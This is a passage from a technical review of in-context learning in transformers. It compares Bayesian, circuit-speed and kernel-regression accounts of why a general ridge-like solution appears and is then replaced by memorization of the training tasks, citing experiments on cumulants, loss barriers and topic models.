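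| Number of chains $M$ | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Crude general, crude memorizing, full memorizing |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Crude general, full general, full memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Crude general, full general |

The network learns the crude general strategy first at almost every $M$. With few chains, it then memorizes, crudely at first and later more accurately, and never learns the full general strategy. The study reports the crude memorizing stage only before full memorizing, not before the full general strategy.

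The two full strategies use different circuits, but both begin with first-layer attention retrieving the previous symbol. The general circuit, called an induction head, then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols that followed them. The memorizing circuit encodes every pair of neighbouring symbols and averages these encodings into a task vector, which identifies the chain. A feed-forward layer then converts the task vector into predictions. When the researchers replaced the task vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the other chain.

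The general circuit forms suddenly, at a time that doesn't depend on the number of chains, $M$. Memorizing takes longer when $M$ is larger, so above a certain $M$ the general circuit forms first. Near $M = 94$, the outcome depends on the random starting weights. Of 64 runs, some learned the full general strategy early and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

To explain this sharp split, the researchers treat the network's output as a gated mix of two circuits. Training shifts the gate towards the circuit that currently predicts better, and that circuit then receives more of the gradient. If the gate adapts faster than the circuits, a small early lead determines which circuit dominates, even when the other would eventually have predicted better.

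They tested this by changing the speed of each strategy:

- To slow the general circuit, they scaled down the gradient on the attention to the previous symbol. The threshold approximately doubled.
- To speed up memorizing, they told the second feed-forward layer which chain the sequence came from. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Both changes should help the memorizing solution prevail at a higher $M$, and both did. Slowing the gradient is the cleaner test because it leaves the architecture unchanged, so it can't affect how much the network can store. Giving the network the chain's identity makes memorizing easier as well as faster, because the network no longer has to identify the chain itself.

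Between the two thresholds, the full general strategy is temporary. The researchers measured the delay between its appearance and the point where the training loss falls below what it can achieve, which requires some memorizing. Apart from a linear term in the fit, the delay follows

$$\text{delay} \propto (M_2 - M)^{-2}, \qquad M_2 \approx 7{,}000.$$

By this formula, it quadruples between 3,500 and 5,250 chains, quadruples again by 6,125, and becomes infinite at 7,000. The estimate uses the median of four runs at each $M$. In larger sets, the loss was still falling slowly, so the runs can't rule out memorization after much longer training.

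The memorized share of chains gives a similar estimate, since it would reach zero near $M = 5{,}000$. The researchers extrapolated each run's share to the end of its learning, so more training would not complete the memorization. When the general strategy fades at intermediate $M$, the network may therefore have memorized only some of the chains.

The researchers suspect that the second threshold reflects a limit on what the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for vectors of up to 100 numbers, which is how many are needed to describe a chain. Removing one hidden layer from the part that reads the task vector cut the threshold tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that writes it had little effect. With a large enough task vector and very many chains, the same circuit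 could also generalize without an induction head.

### How much applies to linear regression

In linear regression, Panwar et al. and Carroll et al. found that the ridge solution is transient and lasts longer with more tasks. This is consistent with both the circuit-speed account and the Bayesian account. The more specific results, including the scaling laws, the shared layer and the effects of slowing one circuit, come from experiments on classification and Markov chains.

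The closest regression data on the scaling law come from Raventós and colleagues. Their threshold roughly doubled whenever they doubled both the dimension and the context length, whereas an exponent of 1.43 would give a factor of 2.7. This doesn't contradict the law, because the dimension and noise changed as well, and the exponent depends on how quickly a particular network memorizes particular data. A direct test would vary only the context length. It would also need several runs at each $M$, rather than the single run Carroll and colleagues used, to show whether runs near the threshold split between two outcomes.

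### When memorization comes first

In grokking, memorization comes before generalization, the reverse of the order in transient ridge. The circuit-speed account allows both orders because either circuit can learn faster, whereas the two main terms of the free energy don't explain grokking. But because the account allows either order, it explains little unless someone measures the speeds separately, as Nguyen and Reddy did.

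A general ability can appear after memorization and then disappear in the same run. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about two groups of invented entities that shared the same pattern of relations. The network first memorized the training facts, then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and finally learned to match each entity with its counterpart in the other group. In some settings with many relations, it later lost the ability to match entities. Moderate weight decay made the matching appear earlier, but strong weight decay prevented it.

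Language models can also lose a general rule during ordinary training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". In one run, it chose correctly 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. It still handled "Tom cried because" correctly. A general preference for "he" had overridden the rule. The parallel with transient ridge is only partial, because this preference is a simple default, whereas dMMSE stores the training tasks.

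Whether a model kept a rule depended largely on how often its training text supported the rule. All nine models trained on simple children's stories, where a female name and "she" often occur close together, kept the pronoun rule. None of the models trained on web text met the criterion for keeping it. Among the Pythia language models, the smallest lost the rule most completely, and those with 410 million weights or more kept it.

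Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories. Replacing every "she" that supported the rule with "he" destroyed the rule in all three runs. A similar edit to the choice between "a" and "an" lowered accuracy gradually from 96% to zero as they changed more of the text. Adding support to the web text, at up to three times its density in the stories, did not restore the pronoun rule, even when they concentrated the additions before the step where the rule had collapsed. Of their 42 preregistered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The failures include the predictions about how much support a rule needs to survive.

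## The general solution as an unfinished memorizing solution

In the Bayesian and circuit-speed accounts, ridge and dMMSE are two separate solutions, and training moves from one to the other. Turnbull and Simon argue that the model is learning dMMSE all along. It learns the simplest parts of dMMSE first, and those parts alone approximate ridge. The model therefore does well on new tasks while it is still underfitting, and does worse on them as it learns the rest.

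This derivation is for kernel regression, which has no internal features that change during training and no circuits that could compete. If kernel regression also passes close to ridge on its way to dMMSE, competing circuits aren't necessary for the pattern.

### Kernel regression and its eigenfunctions

A kernel is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression compares a new input with every training input and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. Training sets only the weights in that sum. Here one input is a whole context, with its $K$ example pairs and the final $x$ strung together into a single vector $z$ of $(D+1)K + D$ numbers. For $n$ training contexts with outputs $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction is

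$$\hat f(z) = \mathbf{s}(z)^\top\left(S + \delta I_n\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathbf{s}(z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the training contexts, the matrix $S$ holds the similarities among the training contexts, and $\delta$ is a small penalty. The formula resembles ridge regression, but it works across training contexts rather than across the pairs in one context. There are no training steps, so the number of contexts $n$ plays the role of training time.

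The eigenfunctions of the kernel show what it learns first. If we average an eigenfunction $\phi_i$ over the data, weighted by similarity, we get the same function back, multiplied by a number $\lambda_i$ called its eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[s(z,z')\,\phi_i(z')\right] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(z).$$

We can write the function to be learned as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients $v_i$. Kernel regression minimizes the squared error plus $\delta$ times $\sum_i \hat v_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\hat v_i$ are the coefficients of its own prediction. A component with a large eigenvalue adds little to this penalty, so a few samples are enough to bring it in. A component with a tiny eigenvalue adds a lot, and the method leaves it out until there is strong evidence for it. On average, kernel regression learns a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\zeta)$ of component $i$, where $\zeta$ solves

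$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta} + \frac{\delta}{\zeta} = n.$$

As $n$ grows, $\zeta$ falls and components with smaller eigenvalues start to contribute. Suppose ten components have eigenvalue 1, a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, and $\delta$ is negligible.

| Samples $n$ | Learned fraction, eigenvalue 1 | Learned fraction, eigenvalue 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 19 | 91% | 1% |
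| 510 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 919 | 99.99% | 91% |

The second group takes hundreds of samples because it has a thousand unknown coefficients and each sample supplies only one equation.

### The three phases

Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The eigenfunctions of these kernels are approximately polynomials in the entries of $z$, and the eigenvalues fall as the degree rises. Kernel regression therefore learns its target one degree at a time, lowest first. The target is dMMSE, the expected output given the context when the tasks come from the training set. Flipping the sign of every entry in a context also flips dMMSE's prediction, so dMMSE contains only odd-degree terms.

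In the first phase, the model learns the degree-one part, $\bar{\mathbf{t}}^\top x$, where $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ is the average of the training tasks. The model does not use the example pairs in this phase, so it predicts the same linear function for every context.

The second phase adds the main degree-three part:

$$\frac{D}{K+D+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i x_i - \frac{K}{D}\,\bar{\mathbf{t}}\right)^{\!\top} x.$$

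The input entries have variance $1/D$ in this setup, so for a true task $\mathbf{t}$ the sum of $y_i x_i$ is about $(K/D)\,\mathbf{t}$. The model's average estimate of the task becomes

$$\bar{\mathbf{t}} + \frac{K}{K+D+1}\left(\mathbf{t} - \bar{\mathbf{t}}\right).$$

The estimate moves from the average task towards the true one, whether or not the true task was in the training set. In five dimensions, it moves 54% of the way with seven pairs and 94% with 100. Learning this part takes about $K^2D^2/2$ contexts, because kernel regression must first fit the coefficients of about that many degree-two components with larger eigenvalues, even though those coefficients are zero.

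Terms of degree five, seven and above follow in the third phase. They contain products of several factors of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the estimate is no longer linear in the true task and moves towards individual training tasks.

A made-up one-dimensional example shows the bend. The training tasks are the slopes $-1$ and $1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and each context is scaled so that its squared inputs add up to 1. $S$ now stands for the single number $\sum_i x_i y_i$, and the dMMSE estimate simplifies to $\tanh(4S)$, which rises steeply through zero and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. A learner limited to multiples of $S$ does best on the training tasks with $0.8\,S$, which is exactly the ridge estimate, $S/(1+0.25)$. If the learner can also use $S^3$, its best estimate is about $1.23\,S - 0.20\,S^3$. The table shows the estimates for two new slopes when the context happens to contain no noise.

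| Terms in the estimate | True slope 0.25 | True slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ (ridge) | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| $S$ and $S^3$ | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| All (dMMSE) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The higher terms draw both estimates towards the training slope of 1. They make the learner better on the slopes $-1$ and $1$ but worse on average on slopes drawn from the Gaussian.

### Cumulants of the task set

The multiple of $S$ matches ridge because it depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. The slopes $-1$ and $1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, just like the standard Gaussian. Cumulants extend the mean and variance to finer features of a distribution. In one dimension, they are the numbers $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$ in the expansion

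$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{st}\right] = \kappa_1 s + \frac{\kappa_2 s^2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_3 s^3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4 s^4}{24} + \dots,$$

where $t$ is a random task and $s$ is any number. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures skewness, or lopsidedness. The fourth, which measures kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, minus three times the squared variance.

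If $t$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average of $e^{st}$ is $\exp(\mu s + \tau^2 s^2/2)$. The logarithm of this average has no terms above $s^2$, so every cumulant above the second is zero. The slopes $-1$ and $1$ have a fourth cumulant of $1 - 3 = -2$, and the coefficient of $S^3$ in the example is proportional to it. With Gaussian slopes, the best coefficient of $S^3$ would be zero.

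In several dimensions, each cumulant is an array with an entry for every combination of coordinates. Turnbull and Simon show that the cumulant of order $\omega$ first appears in full at degree $2\omega - 1$, although sums of its entries can appear earlier. This degree is one for the mean, three for the covariance, five for skewness and seven for kurtosis. Ridge is the best predictor for Gaussian tasks, so it has none of the terms that come from skewness or kurtosis.

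A finite set of $M$ tasks drawn from a Gaussian has nonzero higher cumulants by chance. Their entries are typically proportional in size to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves them. More tasks also make the covariance more even across directions, which improves the degree-three part. In this account, increasing the number of tasks matters only because it makes the set more Gaussian, and the transformer experiment with reduced kurtosis tested that claim.

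Even a few training tasks can be enough for a network to handle new ones if their mean and covariance are right. Turnbull and Simon placed four training tasks in three dimensions at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that their mean was exactly zero and their covariance exactly the identity matrix. They then trained a network with fixed features on contexts of 96 pairs. It handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not started to memorize after nearly a billion contexts, though the theory implies that it eventually would. This was a single run with an unusually long context.

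Ridge is not exactly the degree-three part of dMMSE, however, because its formula contains a matrix inverse, which adds terms of degree five and above. With seven pairs in five dimensions, the degree-five term would move the estimate a further 22% of the way to the true task. A kernel learns this term only at degree five, where skewness also starts to pull the estimate towards the training tasks.

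With 15 pairs in eight dimensions, the degree-three part goes only 63% of the way to the true task, while ridge regression at low noise gets close to it. Panwar and colleagues found a transformer whose loss matched ridge's at every context length before it specialized, so it must have learned higher-degree parts of ridge before the memorizing parts. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that when the tasks have little skewness, networks with trainable features learn the useful degree-five term early, but they don't derive this from the kernel theory.

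### Fifty thousand samples and a trillion

The main example has 16 training tasks in five dimensions, seven pairs per context and a noise variance of 0.1. Turnbull and Simon ran kernel regression on up to 50,000 contexts, with 20 repetitions on the same task set. In this range, the measured errors on both training and new tasks closely match the theory.

The rest of the curve, up to $10^{12}$ contexts, is an untested prediction. It extends to 20 million times as much data as the largest run and includes the third phase, in which the new-task error rises to that of dMMSE. Exact kernel regression can't be run on that much data because it has to store the similarity of every pair of training contexts.

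Two choices also made the computed part easier. The researchers adjusted the inputs in each context so that the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ was always the same multiple of the identity. Ridge is then a constant times $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the degree-three form. They also designed a special kernel whose predictions are always linear in the final $x$ and which leaves out the even degrees, so it needs no data to rule out most of the terms that dMMSE lacks. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with enough data, but call this an informed guess.

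Better evidence for the third phase comes from random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is frozen at random values. These networks approximate a kernel, and gradient training lets them learn from far more data. Turnbull and Simon trained networks with 8,192 features on eight tasks in four dimensions, using about 3.4 billion contexts, and averaged the results over three runs. Between 100,000 and a million contexts, the new-task error dropped below dMMSE's as the networks learned the degree-three part. The error was lowest once they had learned that part fully. Beyond about 10 million contexts, it rose back towards dMMSE's as the degree-five part grew. The general solution was therefore transient even though the networks' features never changed. The estimate of $K^2D^2/2$ gives only 200 contexts for this problem, so it doesn't predict how long gradient training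 takes.

They also trained such networks on 1 to 1,024 tasks in eight dimensions. The new-task error was close to dMMSE's with up to four tasks, then approached ridge's until about 64 tasks. But they stopped each run once it was close to the best possible degree-three error, and they estimate that the degree-five part would need at least a hundred times more data. So the comparison shows how $M$ affects the quality of the general solution in these networks, but not how it affects the start of memorization.

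The derivation behind the theoretical curves relies on several approximations:

- It replaces the kernel with a power series in the inner product of two contexts. This is accurate only if nearly all contexts have about the same length as vectors.
- The coefficients of that series must fall steeply with degree, or the model would not finish one degree before starting the next.
- Turnbull and Simon have not proved that their procedure finds the right eigenfunctions in general. They sketch a possible proof and compare the results with numerical ones for four kernels, which agree well.
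- The simple formulas for the higher-degree terms hold for contexts with many more pairs than dimensions, while the main example has seven pairs in five dimensions. The simple degree-three formula also assumes that the tasks vary equally in all directions.
- The formula for the error treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables and is exact only in a limit. It was inaccurate for some problems with one-dimensional inputs, but worked in all the higher dimensions they tested.

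The inputs are Gaussian throughout, and the theory covers only linear tasks. These limits make the position of the third phase at very large $n$ uncertain, but they don't undermine the order of the phases, which the random-feature networks reproduced.

### Counting parameters in a topic model

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* calculates the amount of data required for specialization in a simpler problem, where the calculation is more direct. The problem uses the same kind of data as the urns of Wurgaft and colleagues. The data source has $M$ topics, each a list of probabilities for $V$ symbols. To produce a document, the experimenter picks a topic at random and draws $T$ symbols from it independently.

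The specialized and general predictors are also the same as for the urns. If symbol $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times among the first $t$ symbols, the general predictor gives it a probability of

$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + V}$$

for the next position.

To specialize, a learner has to estimate the topics. Each list of probabilities sums to one, so the source has $M(V-1)$ free parameters. Suppose that every document is long enough to reveal its topic. In $N$ training documents, each topic then accounts for about $NT/M$ symbols. Estimating $V-1$ free probabilities from $m$ symbols leaves an average excess loss of about $(V-1)/(2m)$, which gives

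$$\text{excess loss} \approx \frac{M(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

This is small only if the number of training symbols, $NT$, is much larger than the number of parameters. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives the same formula, provided the documents are long enough to determine the topics, for an ideal Bayesian learner that is given the source's rules but not its topics, and no learner can do better than this one on average over random topics.

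The general predictor is much easier to learn. Apart from a rescaling, it is a linear function of the symbol counts, and a linear map from $V$ counts to $V$ probabilities has $V^2$ parameters. A learner that has to estimate them all has an excess loss of about $V^2/(2NT)$ over the ideal general predictor, regardless of $M$.

With 512 topics, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols, a learner would need about 6,200 documents to bring the specialized predictor's excess loss down to 0.01, but only 400 for the general predictor. After 400 documents, almost half of the topics would not have occurred yet, so the learner couldn't have stored them all.

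The general predictor becomes worthwhile when the loss from estimation error falls below $G$, its gain over guessing every symbol with equal probability. This happens at about $V^2/(2TG)$ documents, and specialization begins at about $MV/T$. The general solution therefore comes first when $M$ is much larger than $V/(2G)$, and the range of data over which it lasts grows in proportion to $M$.

The argument for the general predictor is weaker than the one for specialization because it assumes a learner that must fit the linear map from scratch. The ideal Bayesian learner is given the process that generates topics, so it could apply the add-one rule before the first training document. The study acknowledges that it doesn't prove the estimation argument applies to trained transformers.

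Experiments with one-block transformers support both scales. Across different values of $M$ and $V$, the loss on training topics follows a single curve when plotted against $NT/(MV)$, and it approaches the specialized predictor's loss at the predicted rate. The loss on new topics first falls at an amount of data that doesn't depend on $M$, then rises once the number of training symbols passes the number of parameters. With 64 symbols and 32 topics, a transformer matched the specialized predictor on training topics and did worse than uniform guessing on new ones. Another transformer, trained on 8,192 topics, followed the general predictor on both training and new topics.

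These curves compare separately trained models, each with a fixed collection of documents, so they show the effect of more data rather than how one model changes during training. In the regression experiments, every training step uses new sequences, so the amount of data and the training time increase together. The counting argument also gives only the minimum amount of data needed to learn the tasks. Carroll and colleagues' models moved away from the ridge solution long after they had seen that much data, so the delay must come from how the network learns.

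### Linear attention and the meaning of memorization

Turnbull and Simon claim that linear-attention models cannot show transience, because they cannot represent dMMSE, as is clear from the formula of Lu and colleagues. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* seems to contradict this claim, since it finds a memorization phase and a generalization phase in a single layer of linear attention.

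Its training set consists of $M$ fixed prompts, each with its own task, and training reuses them at every step. The prediction is linear in the weights, so the loss is a quadratic function and the path of the weights has an exact solution. Along each principal direction $i$ of the loss, with curvature $\Lambda_i$, the weight at time $t$ is

$$w_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t}\,w_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)w_i^*,$$

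where $w_i^*$ is the final value. Directions with high curvature settle first, much as kernel regression first learns the components with large eigenvalues.

In ten dimensions the model has 110 trainable weights. Ten prompts can't determine them, so the model fits those prompts almost perfectly but gets worse on new ones. Increasing $M$ raises the final training loss and lowers the final loss on new prompts, so the relative gap between them shrinks sharply.

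The study's results are consistent with Turnbull and Simon's claim. Memorizing in the study's model means fitting particular prompts, including their inputs, whereas dMMSE stores tasks that recur with new inputs. The reported losses on new prompts either rise or fall, and none falls and then rises. Even if one did, it would be ordinary overfitting to a small data set, which the claim doesn't rule out. The study says the weights approach a "ridge solution", but this is a regression over the whole training set, not the ridge predictor for one context.

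*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* uses recurring tasks. Its kernel learner passes every input through a fixed nonlinear map before linear attention. Its feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then learns a nonlinear function of the result. In the main example, both train on 24 tasks in 32 dimensions, with 1,024 pairs per prompt.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
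|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner's attention matrix has about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. With enough prompts, the larger matrix lets it fit the 24 training tasks more closely, but it does much worse on new ones. It fits the training tasks better only when $M$ is small and there are many prompts. Fixed features may be enough for in-context learning, as Turnbull and Simon's title claims, but in this comparison learned features generalize better from few tasks.

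The kernel learner also needs a context of about $D^k$ pairs to recover the degree-$k$ part of the target, so it gains one degree at a time as contexts grow. The feature learner starts to use all degrees together once the context has about $D$ pairs. This result concerns context length, not the amount of training, but it is a reason to doubt that transformers learn dMMSE in the strict order of degree that the kernel theory predicts.

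## Two competing solutions or one solution learned gradually

In all the accounts, models at intermediate $M$ predict like ridge early in training and like dMMSE later. The Bayesian and circuit-speed accounts treat ridge and dMMSE as two separate solutions, while Turnbull and Simon argue that ridge is only a partly learned dMMSE.

Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the training tasks in dMMSE with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that Gaussian as its prior. Ridge with a standard Gaussian prior is therefore dMMSE without the cumulants above the second, apart from small differences between the mean and covariance of the training tasks and those of the standard Gaussian. But predictors with such closely related formulas can still need very different weights, so the formulas alone can't settle whether the network learns two competing solutions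 or one solution gradually.

### Where the expectations differ

| | Two competing solutions | One solution learned gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different circuits, or different regions of weight space, compute ridge and dMMSE | Training adds corrections to weights that already compute something like ridge |
| Loss landscape | High loss may separate the two solutions | The loss falls along a continuous path |
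| Predictions midway | A weighted average of ridge's and dMMSE's, at least in the simplest version | Ridge plus the first corrections |
| Start of memorization | Depends on the gaps in loss and complexity, or on the speed of the memorizing circuit | Depends on the lowest cumulants that distinguish the tasks from a Gaussian |

The two views share many of these predictions. Under both, models should move away from ridge later as $M$ grows. The general solution can also remain in a model that has memorized, under the first view because two circuits can coexist, and under the second because a correction leaves its starting point in place. The spikes in the LLC near the critical time could come from either a move to a new region or many corrections in quick succession.

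Predictions made midway through training would distinguish the two views better. In the earlier example with training slopes of $-1$ and $1$, ridge's estimate for a new slope of 2 was 1.60 and dMMSE's was 1.00. The learner with only the first correction estimated 0.87, which is below both, so no weighted average of the two can produce it. The close fits in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* use only sequences from training tasks, so they don't test whether estimates for new tasks fall outside the range between ridge's and dMMSE's.

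### Loss barriers between trained models

Raventós and colleagues studied the loss landscape by averaging the weights of two trained networks. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of the two sets of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The loss barrier $B$ is the amount by which the loss at $\bar{w}$ exceeds the mean of the two networks' own losses:

$$B = L(\bar{w}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[L(w_1) + L(w_2)\bigr].$$

If both networks lie in the same basin, or valley, of the loss landscape, the network halfway between them also has a low loss, so the barrier is small. For the one-parameter loss $(w^2-1)^2$, the weights $-1$ and $1$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint, $0$, has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

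Barriers can also appear between networks that compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy blends unrelated units. Raventós and colleagues reduced this problem by starting all their networks from the same weights and using the same inputs and noise, so that only the tasks differed. They trained four small models at each $M$ and four with unlimited tasks, then paired each finite-task model with each unlimited-task model, giving 16 pairs at each $M$. They measured the loss on the finite-task model's own training tasks and used the six pairs of unlimited-task models as a baseline.

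For models trained on about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the loss barriers between these models and the unlimited-task models were small, so they lie in the same basin. The barriers were large for models trained on fewer tasks. The unlimited-task models were also closer in weight space to models trained on many tasks than to models trained on few.

These results fit the view that memorizing models occupy a different region. They also show that the transformers don't behave like the fixed-feature networks in the kernel theory. When predictions are linear in the trained weights, averaging the weights also averages the predictions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The barrier is then

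$$-\frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f_1-f_2)^2\right],$$

which is never positive. A large barrier therefore means that the transformers' features changed, or at least that their predictions are far from linear in the weights. This doesn't refute gradual learning, because a nonlinear network could still learn the parts of dMMSE in the same order.

The barriers don't track the task-diversity threshold exactly. For the small model, the threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. At $2^{12}$ tasks, training on more data moves the model towards ridge regression, but a large barrier still separates it from the models trained on unlimited tasks.

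The comparison also uses the final weights of separate runs, whereas transient ridge happens within one run. If a model moves from ridge to dMMSE while its training loss falls, its training path is a low-loss route between them, even if the straight line crosses a barrier. Measuring the barrier between a model's weights at its critical time and its final weights would be more informative.

### Tasks between the training tasks

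For their test on tasks between two training tasks, $\mathbf{t}_i$ and $\mathbf{t}_j$, Raventós and colleagues used the path

$$\mathbf{t}_\alpha = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{t}_i\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{t}_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\mathbf{t}_i+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t}_j}{\lVert\alpha\,\mathbf{t}_i+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t}_j\rVert}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The rescaling keeps the length of the task vector at the average of the two endpoints' lengths. Without it, task vectors near the middle could be very short, which would make their outputs small and easy to predict.

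Two random tasks in eight dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the midpoint is about 45° from each. A predictor that settles on either task has an excess loss of about 4.7 at the midpoint, more than half the variance of the noise-free outputs. The base model matched dMMSE at the midpoint when $M$ was small and ridge when $M$ was large. Goddard and colleagues ran a similar test on their caps of unit-length tasks, and transformers again did about as well as dMMSE with few tasks and better with many, whatever the width of the cap.

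The model trained on 1,024 tasks had a midpoint loss between those of dMMSE and ridge. Both views can explain this, because a mix of the two predictors and a ridge solution with a few corrections could have the same average loss. Comparing the estimated task vectors would distinguish the two views better than comparing losses.

### Why blurred memory doesn't fit

A third possibility is that the network stores all the training tasks, but imprecisely, as in the smoothed dMMSE predictor of Raventós and colleagues. If the Gaussian cloud around training task $m$ has variance $s^2$, the estimate for that cloud is

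$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}_m=\left(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}I_D\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top Y+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\,\mathbf{t}_m\right).$$

For the cloud around task $\mathbf{t}_m$, the estimate comes from ridge regression with a penalty that pulls it towards $\mathbf{t}_m$ instead of zero. The smoothed predictor averages the $M$ estimates, weighted by how well each cloud fits the context. With very narrow clouds, it becomes dMMSE. With very wide ones, it approaches least squares without a penalty. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the smoothed predictor does worse on new tasks than the transformer, even at the best cloud width.

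Blurred memory and gradual learning are both forms of incomplete memorization, but they change the prior differently. Blurring adds independent Gaussian noise to the tasks, which increases their variance and leaves every higher cumulant unchanged. For the slopes $-1$ and $1$, a blur with variance 0.25 raises the variance from 1 to 1.25, while the fourth cumulant stays at $-2$. A learner that has acquired only the lowest terms has the correct variance of 1 but does not yet account for the fourth cumulant. The smoothed predictor's failure is therefore not evidence against Turnbull and Simon's account.

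### Changing the cumulants without changing $M$

If memorization depends on the higher cumulants of the task set, removing them should delay it even when $M$ stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this in their experiment with reduced kurtosis. They trained 12-layer transformers of width 256 on an eight-dimensional problem with 256 tasks and a noise variance of 0.25. Training ran for 300,000 steps with a batch size of 64, or 75,000 sequences per task, at a constant learning rate and without weight decay.

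They transformed each task set so that its mean was exactly zero and its covariance exactly the identity matrix. The sets then differed only in their higher cumulants. In the table, the size of a cumulant is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Task set | Third cumulant (skewness) | Fourth cumulant (kurtosis) | Start of memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 random vectors | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Earliest |
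| 128 vectors and their negatives, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.39 | Later |
| 128 vectors and their negatives, no kurtosis | 0 | At most 0.002 | Not within 300,000 steps |

Including the negative of every vector cancels all the odd cumulants. To adjust the kurtosis, Turnbull and Simon started from 128 random vectors and moved them numerically until the kurtosis along 6,000 random directions was close to either 0.3 times its initial value or zero. They also penalized the sixth cumulant, with less weight.

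All three models first approached ridge, then began memorizing in the order the kernel theory predicts. With no skewness, the first memorizing term has degree seven and depends on kurtosis. Without kurtosis, only the sixth and higher even cumulants remain, and the theory predicts that the model learns their terms much later. Turnbull and Simon report the order but not the delays in steps, and the run on the set without kurtosis gives only a lower bound on the delay.

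The two symmetric sets give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in kurtosis. The random set also differs from them in skewness and symmetry. A symmetric set that kept its original kurtosis would separate these effects. That kurtosis was 7.95, higher than the random set's because 128 independent vectors vary more than 256 do. The reduced set therefore still has a little under half the random set's kurtosis.

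Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. But the number of tasks limits how Gaussian a set can be. By a rough count, 128 vectors in eight dimensions have 1,024 adjustable numbers. The fourth cumulant has 330 distinct entries, so the vectors can cancel it, but the sixth has another 1,716, which is more than the adjustable numbers available.

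### Whether a smaller loss gap explains the delay

The Bayesian account would predict the same delay if the altered task sets had a smaller loss gap between ridge and dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon say the dMMSE predictors for the three sets differ too little to explain when memorization starts. However, their claim is based on the loss on new tasks, whereas the free energy formula uses the loss on training tasks.

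Ridge's training loss is exactly the same for all three sets. Its estimate is linear in the outputs, so its average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, which are the same in each set. Any difference in the gap must therefore come from dMMSE.

With no pairs in the context, dMMSE's estimate is zero for every set. Identifying one task among 256 takes eight bits, and the first pair provides about 2.5. After perhaps four or five pairs, dMMSE has usually identified the right task, regardless of the kurtosis. Its loss can therefore differ noticeably between the sets only in a few early predictions. A large difference in the total gap seems unlikely, and computing dMMSE's training loss for each set would test this.

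The Bayesian account could still explain the delay through complexity, if dMMSE had a higher LLC for the altered sets, but nobody seems to have measured this. The account could also include more than two solutions, because the free energy formula applies to any number of regions. A model near ridge might move first to a solution with only the lowest corrections. Removing kurtosis would eliminate the benefit of that first move while leaving the total gap about the same. This would predict the delay, but only by assuming that the model learns dMMSE in stages.

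The circuit-speed account could explain the result in a similar way. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification experiments, removing a weak clue about the hidden label made it harder for the copying circuit to form. Low-order cumulants might likewise provide the first useful gradient for a memorizing circuit. All these accounts can accommodate the result, but only Turnbull and Simon specified in advance which statistics should matter, so the result is the strongest evidence for gradual learning in transformers.

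### Inside regression transformers

Tracing the circuits would show more directly whether a model has two mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* did this for Markov chains. No study appears to have traced a complete ridge or dMMSE circuit in a trained regression transformer.

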